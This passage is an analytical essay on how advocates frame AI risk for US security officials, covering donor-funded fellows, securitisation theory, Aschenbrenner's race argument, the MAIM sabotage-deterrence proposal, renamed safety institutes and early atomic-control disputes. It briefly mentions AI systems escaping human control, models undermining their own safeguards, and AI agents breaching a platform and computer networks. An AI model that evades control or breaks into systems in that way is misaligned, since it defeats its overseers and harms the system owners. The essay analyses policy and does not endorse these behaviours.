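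But the commission also urged the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Calvert's argument implies that this recommendation deserved more weight because it came from people who otherwise wanted the military to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, but this is poor evidence that the recommendation had influence, because the commission had described human control as existing policy.

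Retired officers might be good messengers for similar reasons. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who co-wrote the foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so it would be hard to dismiss him as an opponent of military AI. But no experiment seems to have tested whether officials find retired officers more persuasive about AI. Rank alone wouldn't be enough, since Calvert's argument applies only when officers speak against their known leaning, and an officer who has campaigned against AI risks for years will eventually be seen as another campaigner.

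AI companies know the most about their own models, but it isn't obvious which way their interests bias them. A company that warns its model could help people build weapons also advertises how capable the model is. Strict rules might hurt its smaller competitors more than they hurt it, but a slowdown would reduce its sales. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) notes that when the Senate invited technology executives to discuss regulation in 2023, critics were sceptical even of those who said they supported it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives officials another reason to wonder about its motives.

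Officials can't correct for a bias unless they know its direction. Suppose a company reports a risk of 0.5, and officials know it shifted the number by 0.2 but not in which direction. The true risk is then either 0.3 or 0.7, and their best guess is still 0.5, which is off by 0.2 in either case.

Officials could rely on less-informed advisers whose aims are closer to their own. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, find that a leader will sometimes drop an aligned adviser to keep a better-informed one truthful, but will replace the informed adviser if that adviser's bias grows too large. Officials could also avoid biased advice by leaving safety decisions to AI companies, but Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that an expert who gets to make the decision learns only what serves the expert's own interests. In some circumstances, an expert who has to persuade someone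 else will gather information equally useful to both.

Outside investigators also have interests that could make officials doubt them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan reports that the next wave of such funding depends on two stock market listings by AI companies. A suspicious official could think that Redwood exaggerates to please a donor who worries about AI, or that it goes easy on companies whose shares may fund its future work.

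### Donor-funded staff and the charge of capture

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife fund, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. According to Lazzaro, each of the three senators leading the work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for staff this way.

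Critics feared that the fellows belonged to a network steering Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain AI companies sooner. One fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains and places such fellows, grew out of an Open Philanthropy programme. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records a $2.87 million contribution for that year's group. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their host offices decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. He argued that the government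 needs its own experts because it can't rely on companies to govern AI.

The coverage became harsher in 2024. In January VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeated an anonymous biosecurity researcher's description of the donors' presence in policy circles as "an epic infiltration". By then much of the criticism was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe belong to it. In March an article in The Daily Beast accused "new age ideologues" of gaining influence over US policy. It cited $25 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND, which had advised on President Biden's executive order on AI. The outlet later corrected its account of RAND's part in that order.

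Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that defence officials had been working on AI safety long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. Beall was then running Gladstone AI, which he said had taken no philanthropic money. Even so, two months later The Daily Beast cited Gladstone's report for the State Department as an example of the movement's influence, although one of the report's co-authors insisted that he wasn't an effective altruist.

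Zwetsloot's answer deals with the accusation that donors tell fellows what to do, but it is less convincing about who becomes a fellow. Horizon says that it doesn't screen applicants for their views, but people who already worry about AI are probably more likely to apply for a fellowship in AI policy. A donor who funds the programme gets more such people into government without giving any instructions. Some fellows do disagree with the donors. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* mentions fellows who have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, and reports nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

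There is little evidence that the fellows changed policy. The Washington Examiner points to Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had a Horizon fellow in his office and introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The paper notes that national security hawks tend to favour limits on chip exports for their own reasons, so Banks might well have introduced the bill without the fellow. The critics infer influence from access, as some advocates do when they claim success.

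In 2023, critics said the effective altruist network was protecting AI companies from regulation. By September 2026, Trump's officials were instead accusing effective altruists of trying to hold the country back, and Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). That same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied groups that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic, and *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) tied them to Moskovitz, a Democratic donor.

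Opponents of AI regulation also have wealthy backers. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Officials who discount warnings about AI because of who funded them should discount reassurances for the same reason.

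The attacks of 2026 also differ from the discounting in Crawford and Sobel's model, where an official wants to know the truth and corrects for the advocate's aims. Forlini describes opponents of regulation who use culture-war language to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. Effective altruists are an easy target for a Republican administration, since 70% of those in a 2024 survey leaned left. Better evidence should help persuade an official who is only correcting for bias, but it won't do much to stop a political attack.

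Officials who reject the advocates may still work on AI risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" in September. In October the administration's new AI task force asked him to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin.

### Different arguments for different audiences

Some advocates respond to this by giving officials a different argument from the one they make in public. They might warn voters about extinction or unemployment but talk to the Pentagon about stolen models and Chinese sabotage. Campaigners already tailor their work to political audiences. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a group that set up a separate campaign to win Republican support for AI safeguards.

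The case for tailoring a briefing is that officials have particular responsibilities. An NSA official can do something about the theft of a model but has no authority over unemployment, so leaving unemployment out saves time and deceives nobody. If the official also concludes that the advocate's aims are close to the NSA's, Crawford and Sobel's model implies that the advocate can convey more information.

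Critics of tailoring arguments to each audience worry that officials will see the versions meant for others. Petitions, interviews and congressional testimony are public, and reporters are already looking for hidden motives. An official who hears about beating China in a private meeting, then finds the same group calling online for a halt to AI development, may decide that the talk about China was bait. The official would then see a wider gap between their own aims and the advocate's, and might discount even the true parts of the briefing.

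How much trust the advocate loses depends on how normal tailoring seems. Suppose an official is 70% sure that an advocate is candid, and thinks that 20% of candid advocates and 80% of manipulative ones give different audiences noticeably different arguments. When the official discovers a mismatch, the 70% falls to

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%.

If the official thinks 60% of candid advocates do this too, the official's confidence falls only to 64%. Washington officials meet lobbyists all the time, so their estimate may be closer to 60%, at least when the mismatch is only in emphasis.

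Contradicting public statements is much riskier for an advocate than omitting them. An advocate can safely leave extinction out of a briefing on model theft if they would defend their public statements about it when the official asked. But an advocate who tells officials that America must win the race and tells the public that everyone should stop is arguing for opposite policies, so one of the arguments has to be insincere.

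Advocates also have less need for a separate private argument than they often assume. Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators did as well when they were about ethics as when they were about competition, and ControlAI won its signatures in Britain for a statement that used the word "extinction". Neither case involved defence or intelligence officials, who might react differently. Nobody seems to have tested how these officials respond when they hear one argument in private and later see a different one in public.

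## What happens when AI risk is argued in national security terms

When an advocate talks to the Pentagon about the theft of AI models instead of human extinction, China becomes the enemy, the United States becomes the victim, and security agencies handle the response. Political scientists use the term *securitisation* for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival. Their theory suggests that the choice of victim and enemy can determine much of the remedy before anyone has discussed it.

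### Who speaks and who has to agree

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Someone with authority, the *securitising actor*, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something, usually a state, called the *referent object*. An audience then has to accept the claim. If it does, leaders can take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as wartime powers or detention without trial.

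Suppose hackers copy an American company's frontier model. The company's lawyers could describe this to a court as a competitor stealing trade secrets, which makes the company the victim and damages the remedy. The national security adviser could describe the same theft to the president as China stealing a weapon. The country is then the victim, and the president might order a counterattack or put the company's laboratories under guard.

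Many people have called AI a threat to survival without gaining the power to close a data centre. Scholars disagree about how much the effect of arguing in security terms comes from the word "security" itself and how much depends on who uses it and when.

Some writers on AI use "securitisation" more loosely. In the March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht treats AI as more securitised whenever decisions about it move from civilian and commercial circles to the security agencies. That can happen without a declared emergency, as when Trump's memorandum of June 2026 brought AI testing into the security agencies.

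### When humanity is the thing in danger

The referent object can be larger than a state, and Buzan and Wæver call securitisation on that scale *macrosecuritisation*. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in March 2023, wrote his doctoral thesis on why states keep failing to act on threats to all of humanity. In a summary reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that no world body has the authority to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. In his account, they hear the same danger described both as a technology that humanity has to survive and as a contest with rivals that the nation has to survive. When the great powers accept the national description, they fear each other more than the shared threat.

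Sears looked at ten cases: international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. He studied three in depth: atomic energy (1942 to 1946), the treaty banning biological weapons (1968 to 1972) and AI (since 2014). The cases of proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter count as at least partial successes.

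He names three conditions that decide which account wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much power the people promoting each account have over audiences at home, and what their interests are
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

All three look unfavourable for AI in Washington. China is a rising power, the Pentagon and the AI companies have better access to officials than most advocates do, and the president expects advanced AI to stay under human control.

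Part of the thesis is true by definition. Sears counts an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to legitimacy warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to reduce the danger. Any failure defined this way leaves humanity in danger, so nobody can cite that as a finding.

His claim about causes is different. He argues that attempts fail *because* the national account wins, which could be false. But the claim becomes circular if a researcher decides which account won by looking at what states did. Building the bomb would then count as proof that a government put the nation first, so putting the nation first couldn't explain why it built the bomb. To test the claim, a researcher would have to classify officials' speeches and memos from before the decision, preferably without knowing the result, and then check whether the classification predicted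 it. The distribution of power is fairly easy to measure this way, but leaders' beliefs are harder because historians tend to infer them from what the leaders later did.

A bigger problem is that a technology's military usefulness could explain both whether officials discussed it in national security terms and whether they gave it up. Atomic bombs offered an enormous advantage in war, unlike the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Officials would naturally discuss the bombs as a matter of national security and refuse to give them up, whatever anyone said about the danger to humanity. Ten cases are too few to settle this, because three conditions that are each either present or absent already make eight combinations, and adding military usefulness makes sixteen.

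Biological weapons also show that a national security argument can favour restraint. The United States gave them up in 1969 partly because officials saw little military use for them.

Scholars disagree about which attempts at macrosecuritisation have succeeded. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, and finds the existing explanations unconvincing and improvised.

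Persuading officials to treat AI as a threat to all of humanity, rather than to their own nation, might also be dangerous. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears's earlier work by asking whether a policy of protecting humanity would safeguard it or globalise power. Somebody would have to hold the exceptional powers, and others would have reason to seize control of a body that could shut down any data centre in the world to prevent extinction.

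Sears's thesis is therefore weak evidence that national security arguments *cause* failure. It is more useful as a list of things to check in a particular document, starting with who is in danger and from whom.

### What the commission took from the argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. In it he predicted that AI would match people at nearly all mental work (*artificial general intelligence*, or AGI) by 2027 and far exceed human ability (*superintelligence*) soon after.

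Aschenbrenner makes the security case in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. It begins with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He expects China to compete by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

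Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously. He says developers may have to delay by six months at a critical point to make their systems safe, and only a country with a comfortable lead could risk the delay. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because any government worried enough to sign one would also see what it could gain by cheating, and a few months of secret work might be enough to win. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

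The argument depends on how China responds to a US crash programme. If the United States would otherwise reach the dangerous stage in 36 months and China in 48, American developers could pause for 12 months and still arrive no later than China. A crash programme that got the United States there in 24 months would allow a longer pause only if China sped up by less than 12 months.

| | China arrives after | Longest American pause | Total time before China arrives |
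|---|---|---|---|
| No crash programme | 48 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Programme, China doesn't react | 48 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Programme, China races too | 30 months | 6 months | 30 months |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern in the last column is general. Going faster never adds to the total time for safety work before China builds the dangerous system. At best it lets Americans spend more of that time studying the system itself, which may well be more useful than studying weaker ones. If China speeds up in response, both the total and the pause can shrink. Slowing China down would add time, and AI companies could do that by securing their laboratories against spies, as Aschenbrenner demands.

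Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's purchasing system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

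| Aschenbrenner's proposals | The commission's AGI recommendation |
|---|---|
| Reach superintelligence before China | Adopted as the goal, for AGI |
| Mobilise industry to build computing power | Adopted, with contracts and the DX rating |
| Lock down the laboratories against spies | Absent |
| Spend part of the lead on safety | Absent |
| Offer China a deal once the lead is secure | Absent |

All twelve commissioners voted for the report, which kept the reasons to hurry but left out Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a lead. A separate recommendation would tighten export controls, which might slow China, but nothing in the AGI proposal deals with a system that its operators can't control.

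The commission also did not show that there was a race. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, said that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024, for Reuters). The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation, and contains no evidence for Helberg's claim. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a government can want a leading AI industry without trying to build superintelligence.

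It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the commission's recommendation. It could have, since the goals match and the commission's information ran up to October 11. One distressed reader from the effective altruism movement wrote "And we contributed" on the forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*. But Congress created the commission to study the security consequences of trade with China, so it hardly needed his essay to see AI as a contest with China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites both the essay and the commission, which shows only that somebody later read the two together. The recommendation's omissions are easier to interpret. Whether or not the commissioners had read Aschenbrenner, his sort of argument let them accept the race without the safety plan, because the race makes sense without it.

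Readers had reasons to be wary of the essay too. Lawfare pointed out in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Lawfare also doubted his timeline, but two more years of rapid progress have weakened that objection.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a security emergency, but it instead pursued commercial deals and loosened export controls.

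### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to make a security argument that doesn't lead to a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company with a large defence contract. They list three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control.

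"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. It argues that satellites would spot the site, that many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing would act to stop the United States from gaining control over China. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause and neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

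Their alternative is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the model's training, then openly attack data centres with cyberweapons, and in the worst case bomb them. This threat should deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff more or less exists already, and that governments should make it safer by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

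The argument works on officials who disagree about AI safety because it gives a state a reason to stop a rival's project whether or not the rival can control its system. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. An official who is sure that machines will always obey can therefore support the same policy as an advocate who is sure of the opposite.

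Whether it would deter anyone is less clear. Let a monopoly on superintelligence be worth 10 to a state, let the project cost 2, and let *s* be the chance that a rival disables it in time. The project is worth trying if

10(1 − *s*) > 2,

so the rival has to succeed more than 80% of the time to deter it. If the monopoly is worth 100, that rises to 98%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, which implies a very large prize and makes their own scheme harder to enforce. A rival could also threaten to do 50 units of damage elsewhere whenever it disables the project. It would then need to succeed only about 65% of the time, but by then it is threatening war.

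Sabotage has to stop an AI project before it succeeds, so spies must recognise a dangerous training run in time and not mistake ordinary commercial work for one. Nuclear deterrence has less of this difficulty, because a country can retaliate after it is attacked. Aschenbrenner predicted much the same attacks on data centres and saw them as one reason the period would be so unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues include loss of control among the threats, which the commission did not. But they also recommend AI-enabled weapons, more AI in military command and more domestic chip production. Officials can adopt those recommendations and ignore the rest, and the commission's example suggests they might.

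They write that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit" percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind. They contrast this with the limit they say Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, three in a million. A 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times higher.

### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test frontier models, and both renamed them in 2025.

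Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and kept its work on the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intentions.

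The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also told the centre to examine foreign systems for back doors and hidden influence, and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. His announcement limited the risk work to "demonstrable risks" and did not mention loss of control. The White House's AI plan the following month did, however, give the centre a supporting role in research on controlling AI.

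Both governments kept the tests for misuse. Britain openly dropped bias from its institute's work, while the United States dropped the word "safety" and left unclear whether loss of control was still covered. The British outcome was close to a success for advocates who worry mostly about catastrophe, but the institute no longer addressed the concerns of those who worry about discrimination.

The renaming may have protected the testing from politicians who disliked the word "safety", but the testing might have survived anyway. In November 2024, before Trump took office, the American institute was already leading a group with the Defense Department and the NSA that tested AI for security risks. Lutnick also complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, so advocates could not count on the word "security" to win over every Republican official.

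### Force for what?

The practical case for arguing in security terms is that few other arguments persuade this government. In February 2025, Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* reported that both parties were keen to outcompete China, and that neither Congress nor the administration planned to regulate AI much. Leicht explains that security arguments appeal to safety advocates because Republicans have very little appetite for regulating a commercial product but might want a strategic military capability to be safe and reliable.

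That may be right for some measures. A rule that makes companies protect their models from Chinese spies sounds like defence, and the same protections could make it harder for anyone else to misuse the models. But the commission's report shows that the security argument is mainly effective as a case for spending money and moving faster. An official who wants to slow down has to explain why China won't benefit, and the security argument makes that harder because its premise is that falling behind is the threat.

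Defenders of the security argument can reply that advocates aren't responsible for this. The Pentagon refused a pause in 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, and gave China and Russia as the reason. If officials were always going to race, advocates lose nothing by talking about theft and sabotage, and they might get better security at the laboratories. This is a fair point about the Pentagon, but it is weaker for legislators and civilian officials who have not yet decided what sort of problem AI is. In the experiment on state legislators, ethical messages did as well as competitive ones, so with audiences like that an advocate may be giving up a workable argument for one that favours speed.

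### Lower safety standards for military AI

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the tests the institutes kept offer less protection than they seem to. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They blame talk of both an arms race and existential risk for lowering the standards for military AI.

They take as their example Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. He was working during an arms race with the Soviet Union but didn't treat the race as a reason to accept more deaths. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate a risk and let others decide whether it was worth taking.

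Safety engineers express such limits as failure rates. A safety system at the lowest of four standard levels may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, while one at the highest level may fail no more than 0.01% of the time. Over 10,000 uses, that works out to 100 to 1,000 failures at the lowest level and at most one at the highest.

AI companies usually test for risks such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or might undermine its own safeguards. Those tests don't measure how often a model fails at a particular job, so a model could pass all of them and still misidentify one military target in twenty. Khlaaf and West worry that officials won't notice the difference, because the companies have borrowed engineers' vocabulary. To an engineer, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Khlaaf and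 West say that AI companies use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe.

The main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. It tested general capabilities instead of applying traditional safety methods, and ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid" experimentation. The Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, had warned that commercial models were unsuitable for operations.

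The point about failure rates is convincing and doesn't depend on views about extinction. Khlaaf and West are less convincing about who is to blame. They describe "AI safety" proponents as working to speed up military adoption, which is true of some AI companies, but most advocates who warn of catastrophe want the opposite. Khlaaf and West also cite Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" won't win the AI future, and argue that vague uses of "safety" made it easier to dismiss. That may be so, but Vance was rejecting the safety advocates' argument rather than using it. Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed also owes more to fear of China than to fear of extinction.

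They also called the more alarming AI capabilities speculative. That claim has been much harder to maintain since AI systems broke into real computer networks in the summer of 2026. But if a model can break into a network by mistake, the military also needs to know its failure rate before relying on it.

### A prediction that can make itself true

Leicht disputes the claim that a security takeover of AI is inevitable. Aschenbrenner more or less assumes that it is, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. In March 2025, Leicht found little sign of such a takeover. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. When Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. China's government seemed to treat AI more like car manufacturing than like its weapons programmes.

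Washington also had good reasons not to take over AI development. Private investors were already paying for it, competition between American companies was working, and a takeover would have cost a lot of public money and annoyed the president's allies in the technology industry.

Leicht suspects that many people predict a takeover because they would gain from one. Large AI companies would get a relationship with the government that newcomers couldn't match, defence contractors would get steady income, and safety advocates would get a message that Republicans might listen to. Other groups then adjust their proposals to fit what they think is coming. Leicht jokes about this reaction, writing "Quick, rename the safety institute!" Britain had renamed its institute a month earlier, and the United States did the same three months later.

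In a hypothetical field of 100 policy groups, 20 always argue about AI risk in national security terms, 30 never do, and the other 50 do so only if they expect at least half of all groups to. If everyone expects 20 groups to argue this way, 20 will, but if a famous essay convinces everyone to expect 70, 70 will. Either forecast would turn out to be correct, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

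He gives several reasons to resist. Secrecy would let officials dismiss outside experts for not having seen the real systems, and it would take decisions about risk away from voters. Military competition could be more reckless than commercial competition. The change would also be hard to undo once companies depended on defence contracts and the Pentagon had a budget to protect.

Hegseth's AI strategy and Trump's memorandum have since partly fulfilled the prediction, but this doesn't prove that the forecasts influenced them. Leicht had argued that general AI models were worth much less to armed forces than to businesses, but by May 2026 the Pentagon was crediting AI and data systems with helping to strike thousands of targets. Systems that useful would attract generals even without the forecasts.

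Leicht would rather leave AI to civilian technology policy, with support from free-market conservatives, opponents of foreign wars and safety advocates. Following his advice would keep the debate public, but advocates would have to persuade a government whose civilian policy at the time was mostly not to regulate AI companies.

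## What earlier disputes between scientists and security officials show

Four earlier disputes between scientists and security officials left enough records to follow them from the scientists' warning to the government's decision. They concern the atomic bomb in the 1940s, biological weapons in 1969, nuclear winter in the 1980s and climate change since 2007. The scientists got most of what they asked for only in the dispute over biological weapons.

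### The atomic bomb, 1944 to 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had to make his case in private, because the atomic bomb was still secret. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of early attempts to govern atomic energy, Bohr urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over how to control it. He warned Roosevelt that the alternative was an arms race. But he didn't explain how to check that countries were complying, or what would happen to existing weapons and factories.

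Few advocates have had better access than Bohr, who met Roosevelt in person. Roosevelt avoided disagreeing with people to their faces, and Bohr left the meeting thinking he had made an impression. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that the idea of informing the world about the atomic bomb project "is not accepted" and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Roosevelt did not show the agreement to any of his advisers, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Later that month, two of his senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, recommended sharing basic atomic science and setting up international inspections. They thought other countries could catch up within four years.

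In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a secret report. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, because a surprise attack would make other countries less likely to trust an American offer to put atomic weapons under international control. It also warned that the United States could not keep the science secret and that other countries would soon have the bomb. But the government's own panel of four eminent physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Officials could therefore reject the Franck Report and still say they were following scientific advice.

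Most officials wanted to keep the bomb. The United States had a smaller army after the war and could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion without it, and some officials expected the monopoly to win concessions. They were also not very worried about an arms race. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, less than four years after he started giving that estimate.

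Groves's estimate depended partly on a secret effort to corner the world's uranium, which he wouldn't discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how he won arguments by pointing out what his opponents didn't know, while secrecy rules kept better-informed critics such as Bush and Conant quiet. Secrecy also hampered military planners, who in January 1946 drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the country had about seven.

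After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public. They lobbied Congress, gave interviews and formed campaign groups. Domestic pressure pushed President Truman to commit to the principle of international control. In March 1946 a State Department committee published a plan that Oppenheimer had largely drafted. Under it, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The authority would spread those plants among several countries, so no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

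The plan also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant adding something that would make it useless for bombs but still usable in power stations. Other scientists, and Groves, soon pointed out that this was impractical. The scientists had been right about how long the American monopoly would last, but too hopeful about a technical solution.

Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which the Soviet Union could not veto, and asked for a survey of Soviet atomic resources as a first step. Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal asked too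 much of the United States too early, requiring it to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December 1946 ten countries on the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin was determined to build a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. The discovery of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 had also turned many Americans against cooperation. Better arguments from the scientists probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

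The scientists did have influence, since their ideas became the basis of an official American proposal, which is more than most advocates achieve. But some of the officials who backed it mainly wanted to satisfy the public or blame Moscow, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mostly for propaganda. Official endorsements therefore made the campaign look more successful than it was.

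### Why the bomb stayed

Governments kept nuclear weapons even after they understood the danger better. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a European Journal of International Relations article that builds on Sears's thesis, gives two reasons.

People disagreed about the danger of the atomic bomb when it was new. Leading scientists called for international control, but Truman was only half convinced and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on the bomb. This is an example of the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people don't understand its dangers until later, when control has become difficult and expensive.

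The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far worse. To use invented numbers, suppose that without the bomb there would be a major war every 30 years on average, killing 50 million people, and that with it there is one every 200 years, killing a billion.

| | Chance of a major war in eight years | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without nuclear weapons | 24% | 1.7 million |
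| With nuclear weapons | 4% | 5 million |

With the bomb, a president who serves for eight years is much less likely to face a major war, even though the average number of deaths triples. Every later president faces the same choice and has the same reason to keep the bomb, so it could stay in place even if no leader ever underestimated the danger.

The second argument is more convincing. Stalin would still have wanted a bomb if everyone in Washington had agreed about the danger in 1946, so disagreement among Americans can't explain much of the failure by itself. The second argument also applies to leaders who agree about the risk but expect someone else to be in office when the disaster happens.

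### Biological weapons, 1969

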